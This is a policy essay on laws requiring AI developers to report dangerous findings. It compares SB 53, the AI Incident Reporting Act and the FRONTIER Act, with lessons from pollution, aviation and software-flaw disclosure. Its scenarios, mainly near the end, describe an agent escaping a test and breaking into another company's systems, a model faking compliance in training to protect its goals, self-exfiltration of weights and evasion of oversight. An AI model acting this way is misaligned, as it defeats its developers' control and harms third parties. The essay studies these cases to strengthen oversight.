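Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose them or end the arrangement. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed, and an evaluator that hopes for continued access may hesitate to publish very damaging findings. The agreements also create no legal duty to tell a regulator about a dangerous finding.

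A law could keep most of the benefit and remove much of this weakness. It could let the company redact the public version of the report but require evaluators to send the regulator the full version, a list of the redactions and the company's reasons for them. It could also require the company to notify the regulator before ending an evaluator's access. If evaluators raised the chance of detection in the earlier example from 20% to 80%, the penalty needed to outweigh the delay would fall from $250 million to $63 million.

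### Choosing a method for each failure

Limited immunity suits near misses. The people involved are often the only witnesses, they usually did not cause the event on purpose, and the regulator gains more from understanding what happened than from fining someone. An engineer whose AI agent escaped from a test environment should be able to report it within ten days to a body with no power to punish. The immunity should not cover a company that keeps running the same test without fixing the fault.

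Concealment needs heavy penalties because a company that decides to hide a result has already weighed the consequences. The maximum fine should rise with the company's revenue, and an executive who knowingly withholds a report should face personal liability, as in the Gree case. Immunity would be harmful if it let a company hide a result for a year, learn that a journalist had it, and then escape punishment by reporting it.

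The biological result could fall under either approach or between them. Suppose the evaluators sent it to a mailbox nobody was reading, and a compliance officer found it two months later. The company should be able to report it at once for a small fixed charge, much as chemical companies did in 1991, provided it also searched for other missing results. If the officer's managers then told the officer to wait until after the model's release, the company would be concealing the result and should no longer qualify for the low charge.

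## Who may see the reports

NASA's scheme for pilots suggests that people report more freely to someone who will keep their secret. But a secret report helps only the people its reader decides to help. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who may read the reports, and some choices are riskier than others under American constitutional law.

### Six possible readers

Suppose a law requires the developer in the biological example to report that its unreleased model greatly helped novices with one step in making a weapon.

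| Reader | What the reader could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | Question the company and compare its result with other developers' | The regulator files the report and does nothing |
| Several agencies | Prepare for an outbreak, check the developer's security | More copies to leak, and each agency may assume another is acting |
| Legislators | Close a gap in the law | They quote the report selectively or leak it |
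| Rival developers | Run the same test on their own models | They learn that the capability is within reach and try to match it |
| Defenders, such as DNA synthesis companies | Refuse dangerous orders | A dishonest employee learns which orders are dangerous |
| The public | Press the company to change, check its science | Criminals read the report too |

Sending the report to one regulator keeps it safest from leaks, but then everything depends on that regulator, as it did on New York's officials in the Citicorp case. Illinois has incident reports sent to two offices, which adds little burden and gives each a chance to notice if the other does nothing.

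Legislators usually need less detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, so some of that evidence has to reach policymakers. Officials may send incident reports to the legislature, but the act's text (reproduced by Counsel Stack) requires them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

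Rival developers are the readers most likely to have the same problem. The TWA crew who hit a mountain near Washington in 1974 had never heard about United's narrow escape on the same approach. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is voluntary, and companies that share information have to consider antitrust law. A federal statute from 2015 protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but it would not obviously cover the results of a biological test.

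### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known American example in favor of publishing reports is an inventory of factory pollution. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Eight months later, a leak at a West Virginia plant with the same parent company sent more than 100 people to hospital. In 1986, Congress required many factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. The duty applies to a factory with at least ten full-time employees if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds.

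EPA publishes the release figures for each factory in the Toxics Release Inventory. Most of the releases are legal, and the reporting law does not limit them but requires that they be disclosed to the public.

Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995, and there is some evidence that publicity contributed. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day EPA first released the data. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

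But other efforts to cut pollution were under way at the same time. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, an international treaty was phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and EPA ran a voluntary programme to halve releases of 17 chemicals by 1995. The inventory has no figures from before 1987, so nobody can tell how fast releases were already falling.

Some of the decline also occurred only in the reports. Factories are allowed to estimate their releases, and a new estimation method can lower the reported figure without changing the amount released. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from air monitors and found that large reported cuts in lead and nitric acid did not appear in the readings.

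A factory that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 can fall below the reporting threshold and disappear from the inventory, although it may pollute almost as much as before. Bennear (2008) estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts, which has its own similar reporting law.

Publication probably did reduce pollution, but the 45% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much. It would be harder to create a similar inventory for AI, because a pound of benzene is the same at every factory, while two developers' test scores are comparable only if they ran the same test. Air monitors outside a factory can also check its reported figures, but checking an AI developer's figures would require access to the model.

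### Software flaws and staged disclosure

A flaw in a web browser is dangerous from the time criminals learn of it until users install a fix. Security researchers have argued for decades about whom to tell about such flaws and when. If they tell only the developer, it may leave the flaw unfixed for months, but if they tell everyone at once, attackers can use the flaw before users have a fix.

Most researchers who find software flaws now tell the manufacturer privately and set a deadline for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives manufacturers 90 days. If the manufacturer repairs the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. If attackers are already using the flaw, the manufacturer gets seven days. In 2020 the team reported that manufacturers were fixing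 about 98% of its findings within the deadline.

Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency when they learn that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

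While the EU was drafting the act, dozens of security experts objected that it would create a store of unrepaired flaws that spies could steal or governments could use for their own hacking. The final text partly addresses this concern by letting the national team delay passing a report to other countries on security grounds. The concern would apply more strongly to a government database of ways to get dangerous biological help from AI models.

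The 24-hour duty also applies only after someone has exploited a flaw. A manufacturer that finds the flaw through its own testing before then does not have to send an early warning. The AI incident laws mostly have the same limit.

In 2026 AI developers themselves began finding software flaws on a large scale. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and held it back from general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so it described only a few. Its policy was to publish the others within 135 days of reporting them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI's disclosure policy, published in June 2025, set no fixed deadline by default. A flexible deadline gives volunteers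 more time when they suddenly receive hundreds of reports, but it also reduces the pressure to fix the flaws.

For many of the unpublished flaws, Anthropic released a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the document, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it matches. The company could later prove what it had known in April without helping attackers before then. A legislature could require developers to file a hash of every dangerous-capability evaluation on the day they finish it. Developers could then not change the document or its date unnoticed, though the hash would not tell the regulator what the evaluation found.

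Staged disclosure does not fit the biological example perfectly, because a browser maker can repair a flaw in weeks while preparing a vaccine takes much longer, and some details may never be safe to publish. But its default seems worth copying. Under a 90-day rule, information becomes public unless somebody gives a reason to withhold it, whereas under SB 53 the default is secrecy.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

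Companies want secrecy because rivals could profit from a report, and governments want it because criminals could use one. A single exemption for "confidential information" does not distinguish between these reasons, although disclosing a trade secret often does the public no harm, and information about a danger may have no commercial value.

The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had requested the amount each shop received in food stamps. The US Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The government does not have to show that releasing it would substantially harm the company.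 Most unpublished AI evaluations would probably qualify for this exemption.

Chemical companies get less protection, because TSCA generally does not let them keep health and safety studies from the public, though they can withhold details of how they make a chemical. A comparable AI rule would let a developer withhold its training methods but not the fact that novices had succeeded.

California chose broader secrecy. SB 53 exempts reports from the state's public records law whether or not they contain trade secrets. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, amendments to the bill also removed a requirement concerning risk assessments for internal models. The state exemption does not bind federal agencies, so if California passed a report to one of them, only federal exemptions would keep it from the public.

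Congress has sometimes restricted how people read dangerous information without making it secret. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals must estimate how far the harm from a worst-case accident would spread. When EPA planned to put the estimates online in the late 1990s, the FBI warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets. Congress stopped the plan in 1999. People may read the estimates in government reading rooms, where they can take notes but not make copies, and can look up only a limited number of distant plants each month. This works well for someone who wants to know about a nearby plant, but it would not work for a weapon recipe, because a single criminal could write the recipe down.

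For the biological result, it makes more sense to divide the report than to choose a single level of secrecy:

- The prompts, the model's answers and the laboratory steps should go to one agency with secure storage and biologists who can understand them.
- Other developers need to know which safeguards failed, and DNA synthesis companies need to know which orders to look out for.
- Legislators and the public could learn, after a delay, that a model gave novices significant help and roughly how much.

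Even the last item reveals something, because a criminal who knows that a model can help has a reason to steal or imitate it. But Anthropic has already warned investors in general terms about AI and biological misuse. A carefully worded public summary would give a criminal little information beyond that warning.

### What the government may make a company say

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies can use it to challenge disclosure laws. The outcome often depends on how closely a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny requires a substantial government interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest.

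The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe costs. The US Supreme Court held that the state could discipline him for the omission. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

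In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the court limited this test. California required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The court found that the test did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. It said it was not questioning familiar health and safety warnings. But it rejected a second notice, for unlicensed centres, partly because California had not shown that the harm the notice addressed was more than "purely hypothetical". An AI company could cite that phrase to challenge a duty to warn about a catastrophe that has never happened.

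Lower courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* reaches. *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* concerned minerals whose sale was financing war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Listed companies had to investigate the source of their minerals and, in some cases, report to the SEC and state on their websites that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 and again in 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington held that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment, because it made companies confess complicity in the war in language the government had chosen. The companies still had to file reports about their investigations.

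California required a cancer warning on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate because a World Health Organization agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, though EPA and other regulators disagreed. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the warning was not purely factual and uncontroversial, even in a version that mentioned the disagreement. Experts disagree about AI catastrophes at least as much as about glyphosate.

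California required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny because the reports revealed the companies' opinions on contentious subjects. Goldman argues in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the Supreme Court has been signalling the opposite approach, under which compelled corporate speech in general would count as commercial and get the lenient test.

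### Emissions and training data

The Ninth Circuit gave clearer guidance on 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Two California laws required large companies to publish information about climate change. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to block a requirement to report emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. This information mattered to investors, and the judges wrote that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets". They also credited studies showing that such reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. A legislature that wants to defend an AI disclosure law should therefore collect evidence that disclosure makes products safer, of the kind researchers have looked for in the Toxics Release Inventory.

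The court blocked requirements that companies report emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties, and how climate change might affect their own finances. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges saw predictions about uncertain future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm as value-laden judgements on a contested subject, unlike reports of past emissions.

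This is only a preliminary ruling, by a divided panel. A lower court must still decide whether the requirement on third-party emissions can be separated from the rest of the law. If it can't, the court may block the valid requirements too. The drafters of an AI law can reduce this risk by stating that if a court blocks one reporting duty, the others remain in force.

A case about AI is now before the same court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He applied intermediate scrutiny but wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility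 of prevailing on the merits", MLex (2026) reported.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) sets out the arguments. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law calls only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, which supports the state on this point. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and a general interest in transparency sets no obvious limit.

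A broad win for xAI could threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win but warns that repeated requests to suspend such laws could make them stop and start unpredictably. The Knight Institute's brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for relaxed review of laws that give users accurate information about commercial products.

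### Why facts for a regulator are safer

Suppose novices in the biological test succeeded 20% of the time without the model and 60% with it. A duty to report those figures closely resembles the emissions rule that survived, because the company ran the test itself and the figures describe what happened. A duty to publish an opinion on whether the model increases the risk of a catastrophe is more like the climate-risk reporting rule that the court blocked.

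A confidential report also avoids much of what troubled the judges in the conflict minerals case, because the company does not have to deliver the government's message to its own customers. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the same Washington court upheld a requirement that an investment manager disclose its holdings to the SEC and noted that the commission was the only audience.

Courts may still strike down a reporting duty when the reports are confidential. The social media companies in *X Corp.* had to file their reports with California's attorney general, as FIRE's *X Corp. v. Bonta* explains, but the law also made those reports public. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required charities to give the attorney general confidential lists of their major donors. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of these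 documents online, and it rarely used the lists to start investigations. That case concerned freedom of association, and an AI test result does not identify anyone's political allies. Still, a government will find it hard to defend a duty to file secret reports if it leaks them and seldom reads them.

SB 53's public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more open to legal challenge than its incident reports. The incident reports are mostly factual and confidential, while the summaries require a company to judge an uncertain future using the state's definition of a catastrophe. California could answer that the summaries concern the company's own product and that the company chooses its own methods. No appeals court has decided which comparison is right, and courts in New York and Illinois do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

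Reports about what customers do with a model are uncertain too. Like reports of supply-chain emissions, they concern third parties, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers has direct records of its use and would not need industry averages.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Even if a state disclosure duty survives a First Amendment challenge, a conflicting federal law can override it. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, and a federal agency can override one only if Congress has given it the power to do so. President Trump's December 2025 order therefore relied on other methods, including a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

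The department has also supported a company's own lawsuit, xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). That law bans a product instead of requiring disclosure, so the case may not show how the department's arguments would fare against SB 53. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

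Congress could override the state laws directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would override state laws related to AI development and extend the 2015 statute on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal year 2035. The override seems more likely to cover laws aimed at frontier developers, such as SB 53, than laws about how people use chatbots.

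As of 6 December 2026, Congress has not overridden state AI laws, and SB 53 remains in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. If Congress displaced the state reporting duties without creating federal ones, the EU's AI Office might receive reports of serious incidents at American companies that no American agency had a right to see.

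## Drafting and testing a duty for frontier AI findings

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026 would create a federal reporting duty for AI developers, but Congress has passed neither. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report what a model can do as well as what it has done, so it comes closer to covering the biological result than any AI law now in force. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, starts from California's list of incidents and closes some of its worst gaps.

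Proposals for reporting capabilities date back to at least 2024. Kolt and colleagues suggested that developers joining a voluntary scheme should pay a deposit, refunded in stages for taking part in good faith. For a compulsory scheme, they favoured safe harbours, which would protect a company from legal liability arising from its reports. Another 2024 proposal, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would have sent evidence of dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator, which would alert the agencies and companies able to prepare defences. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biology. Its compulsory regime would start only after deployment, which is too late for the biological test.

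### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set thresholds for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety and to designate the models and developers that meet them. The thresholds can depend on capability instead of computing power, so the Secretary could cover a small but dangerous model that SB 53 does not cover. The bill also covers a company that modifies an existing model enough to meet a threshold.

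Designation could leave out the models that matter most. A "covered model" is one the Secretary has designated, and the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities that developers have to report. But the developer of an unreleased model may be the only one who knows what it can do, and could argue that it owes no report on a model the Secretary has never heard of. The bill should automatically cover every new model from a designated developer.

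A developer would have to report any of the following:

- behaviour expressing that a model is attempting to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of a model's weights, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
- capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
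- evidence that a model can, "when unprompted", materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for security or safety;
- capabilities that could materially help people to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- certain near misses;
- anything else the Secretary adds by rulemaking.

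The capability items are the bill's main advance, because none of them depends on an injury, a release or a criminal who wants to use the model. The item on AI research needs redrafting, however. Engineers normally prompt a model to do research, so a company whose models wrote most of its experiments could say that they never did so unprompted. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes this item as evidence that a model can "autonomously" accelerate AI development. "Autonomously" would work better than "unprompted", because a model can carry out a long project autonomously after a single instruction.

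**Behaviour in tests.** The bill excludes some behaviour that appears in tests, but only from the first item on the list. The exclusion applies only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. This is narrower than SB 53's exclusion, which has no condition about deployment. The bill has an exclusion because evaluators deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and having to file a separate report each time they succeed would discourage such tests. But evaluators run these tests mainly to learn how a model would behave in deployment, so the last condition requires the company to answer the most uncertain question before it knows whether it must report. Requiring a quarterly table of results from all such tests would be simpler.

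The bill's near-miss clause covers an event that was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk, and was prevented only by luck or another circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such circumstances include a third party's conduct and a user's lack of skill or intent. If a user got round a model's safeguards, obtained help with a weapon and then lost interest, the developer would have to report it.

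The word "only" excludes close calls. Suppose four of a developer's five safeguards fail and the last one stops the user. The near-miss clause does not apply, because the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, but a regulator would want to know about the four failures. Wei and Heim use a broader working definition, under which a near miss is any event that could have resulted in harm but did not, whatever prevented it. If every blocked request counted, this definition would produce too many reports. A workable compromise would be to require a report whenever a safeguard fails after the developer has described it to the government as effective.

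**Knowledge and the deadline.** The developer must report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes," that reportable activity has occurred. Read literally, this requires the developer to actually hold the belief, so the seven days might never begin if its managers unreasonably refuse to accept a test result. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because its deadline, like New York's, starts when the developer learns the facts, whatever its managers conclude from them.

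The size of a trial affects what it is reasonable to believe. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 60% succeed with it. With ten people in each group, that is two successes against six, and if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 17% of the time. With twenty people in each group, the chance falls to about 2%. A manager could honestly doubt the smaller trial. But the bill covers capabilities that "could" materially help with a weapon, so it does not seem to require proof. A drafter could remove the doubt by borrowing the chemical rule's standard of information that "reasonably supports the conclusion".

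The developer must describe, as far as it knows, what it found, when it found it, any safeguard that failed and any suspected implications for security or safety. It must send more information as it learns more. The Secretary must require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of those reports within 48 hours.

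The bill probably contains a drafting error in its rule for other reports. It gives the Secretary 30 days to inform Congress of reports under "paragraph (2)", but in that subsection paragraph (2) covers supplemental reports. On a literal reading, Congress might never hear about an initial report of a dangerous capability whose risk is not imminent if the company filed no supplemental report. Moran's office says Commerce would have to notify Congress within 48 hours of evidence that a model can improve itself, but the text requires this only if the risk is imminent or ongoing.

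Reports would be exempt from federal and state public records laws. The Secretary could share them with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, but would not have to reply to the reporting developer, warn other developers, or publish a summary.

The use restriction would bar courts and agencies from using a report, or material the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the company that filed it. Governments also could not use the submitted information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. They could still use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and the company would remain liable for anything that others could establish from independent information.

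The protection for the report is reasonable. It does not cover the company's original evaluation of its model, which a court could still order the company to produce. The ban on using information to "regulate" is too broad. If several reports showed that a common safeguard did not work, Commerce might want to require a better one. Commerce would cite the exception for preventing risks, and the companies would cite the ban. The ban also protects deliberate misconduct as fully as accidents, while the waiver for pilots covers only inadvertent violations.

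**Penalties.** The Secretary could impose up to $2 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. In the earlier example, a developer expected reporting to cost it $50 million and saw a 20% chance of discovery if it stayed silent. The expected maximum penalty would reach $50 million after 125 days of silence, compared with $200,000 under SB 53.

Daily penalties also make it more expensive to report late. A company that reported 100 days after the deadline could owe $200 million, and its own report would show when it discovered the information. The Secretary must consider good-faith efforts to comply when setting the amount, but a small fixed charge like the one in the chemical amnesty would reassure companies more.

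Moran's bill gives the Secretary strong powers to investigate breaches, including subpoenas. But it does not require any testing, so a company could avoid some reports by testing less. It also does not protect whistleblowers or make a named officer personally responsible, and its penalties are useful only if someone inside the company is willing to reveal a missing report.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses nearly the same four categories of critical safety incident as California, but it removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would be reportable. The categories for harm from a catastrophic risk and for deception of the developer stay much as they are, and a dangerous capability still does not count as an incident.

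A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, or 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if lives were in imminent danger. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report, and state attorneys general could choose to receive copies. Members of the public could also report incidents, so a company could report finding another company's agent on its servers. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. It would also apply to smaller frontier developers, which would close a gap in California's law.

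Findings about capabilities would reach the government more slowly. A large developer would send a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. When releasing a model, a developer would publish its risk assessments and their results. It could redact the published version but would have to send the Under Secretary the full one. Under SB 53, the company only has to keep the full version for five years.

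The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would assess risks from both internal use and release at least every six months, and send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company could not soften the report first, although it could have argued with the verifier beforehand. This is a better way to report bad findings than having the company write a summary about itself.

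One clause would weaken the law over time. It would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though the bill directs the Under Secretary to account for more efficient algorithms. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

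### What GovAI and the Carnegie report add

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. Moran's bill follows three of them fairly closely: it covers near misses, it covers events during training, evaluation and internal use, and it offers a safe harbour. It does little about the other four. Developers would not have to preserve particular data or make it easier to tell which agent did what. The bill would not require an independent investigation of serious incidents. Companies would report the steps they were taking to reduce a risk, but no official would have to check that they had taken them or share the lessons with other developers.

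The recommendation on independent investigations may be the most valuable of the four. GovAI points out that the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face break-in produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. It adds that even the EU, which OpenAI did notify, does not require an outside investigation. The American model for such investigations is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes but does not write aviation rules or punish anyone. People suing over a crash cannot use the board's report as evidence. An AI equivalent could let a company speak frankly to investigators without stopping a regulator from building its own case.

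Ziosi and twelve co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November, present California's law as a first step that the state will need to strengthen. They want it to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they list how to sort that information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risks for years. Governments often neglect sorting when they create a duty. An office that receives one report of a stolen model and 300 reports of agents opening the wrong file needs a rule for what to read first.

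They also describe a dilemma, since acting too early may entrench policies that do not work and acting too late may leave people exposed. One response is a duty to report findings, which burdens companies little compared with a limit on what they may build and gives legislators evidence for deciding whether such a limit is necessary.

### Three findings under the two bills

**The biological test.** Moran's bill would probably require a report within seven days, because its weapons item does not exclude tests or depend on release. The company could still argue that help with one step is not "material", or that novices remain far from the sophistication the bill requires. The success of these arguments might depend on the step, since help with finding a supplier matters less than help with a step that trained people have failed at. A drafter could end the dispute by requiring companies to report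 significant help with any listed step, and keeping the list secret.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the result is not a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary might first see it in a quarterly summary, if the company connected it with internal use, or in a verifier's report up to six months later. Otherwise, the company could wait until the day of release to disclose it.

**The agent that leaves its test.** Suppose an agent in a hacking test finds a way onto the internet and enters another company's systems, as happened at Hugging Face. Moran's bill covers behaviour that shows a model attempting to gain unauthorised access. The developer might invoke the exclusion because it designed the test to elicit hacking. But the developer did not ask the agent to attack a real company, and the attack is good evidence of what the agent might do in deployment. The agent's hacking skill could be reportable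 separately as a cyber capability. The developer would have to report the attempt even if the other company had blocked it.

The FRONTIER Act would probably treat this as a loss of control and require a report within 72 hours. But the Act does not define that phrase, and a developer could say that the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given and would have stopped if told to. The Act should define it to cover any model that acts outside the systems its developer authorised, whether or not the model would have obeyed an order to stop.

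Both deadlines depend on when the developer finds out. If its monitoring is poor, the victim may know days before it does. The law could require developers to keep a staffed contact point for warnings from victims, and could count the deadline from when a warning arrives there.

**The model that protects its goals.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes during training that it disagrees with the answer its trainers want, but will give that answer so that they do not change its goals. It then gives the answer. Nobody is hurt, the model has no access to the outside world, and the answer looks good.

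Moran's bill might cover this as behaviour expressing an attempt to deceive evaluators or resist modification. The exclusion would not obviously apply, because training is not an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour. But a company could reply that the model's words are not an attempt, and that a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces its answer. The company's argument would be stronger if the model had considered the plan and rejected it.

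The FRONTIER Act would probably not cover the finding. Its deception clause applies only if the model subverts the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. One passage of reasoning could hardly show that, though the same passage in thousands of training runs might.

| Finding | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model helps novices with one step towards a weapon | Probably caught, in 7 days, if the Secretary has designated the model | Missed by the incident duty; may appear in later summaries or assessments |
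| An agent leaves a test and enters another company's systems | Caught, in 7 days or less | Probably caught, in 72 hours, but "loss of control" is unclear |
| A model reasons in training about protecting its goals | Unclear whether this counts as an attempt | Probably missed |

Moran's item on evasion and deception, unlike his items on weapons and cyberattacks, does not require a serious risk, so it could cover minor incidents. For example, a coding agent that tries a password it should not use has attempted to gain unauthorised access, and a company running thousands of agents may see this every day. The company should report the first example of each new kind of behaviour in full and only count the rest.

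The third finding also creates an unusual risk of evasion. A developer could have fewer findings to report if it trained the model not to write such thoughts down, and the model might keep the goal while the evidence disappeared. The duty should therefore require developers to disclose any training intended to change what models write about oversight or their own goals in their reasoning.

### No agreed thresholds

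Companies can fairly object that there is no agreed limit on how much help with a weapon is too much. Words such as "materially" and "serious" leave room for honest disagreement, and a company that guesses wrong under Moran's bill could owe $2 million a day. Chemical companies made the same complaint about "substantial risk", but they at least had official safe levels for well-known substances.

The industry has accepted vague wording when no penalty is involved. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers "capabilities of concern" and that details of how it works are unclear. Developers evidently think they can recognise such a capability well enough to tell their rivals about it.

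A drafter can reduce the problem by using different measures to decide who is covered and what they must report. Computing power is a suitable measure for deciding who is covered. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the California report considered training compute perhaps the most attractive threshold for policymakers and cautioned against thresholds based on company features such as number of employees. A regulator should also be able to extend the duty to a smaller model that proves dangerous.

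For the second decision, a developer following the pesticide rule would compare the new finding with earlier reports and would not have to decide whether the total amount of help was too much. A dangerous model that was no worse than the previous one would go unreported, but the government would already have a report on the previous model.

### Tests that change

Results are hard to compare when the tests change. Suppose that in the developer's first trial, the model raises novices' success rate from 20% to 60%, a gain of 40 percentage points. A year later, the developer tries a better model on a harder test, and success rises from 10% to 40%. The gain is now only 30 points, so a reader might conclude that the new model is less dangerous. If the developer also ran the old test on the new model and success rose from 20% to 85%, the 65-point gain would make it clear that the new model helps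 novices more.

The law should therefore require developers to run the old and new tests side by side at least once before retiring the old one. Trials with people are expensive, so a regulator might accept a smaller sample or an automated version. The developer would also have to keep the old test secret, because a model trained on its questions would get a misleading score.

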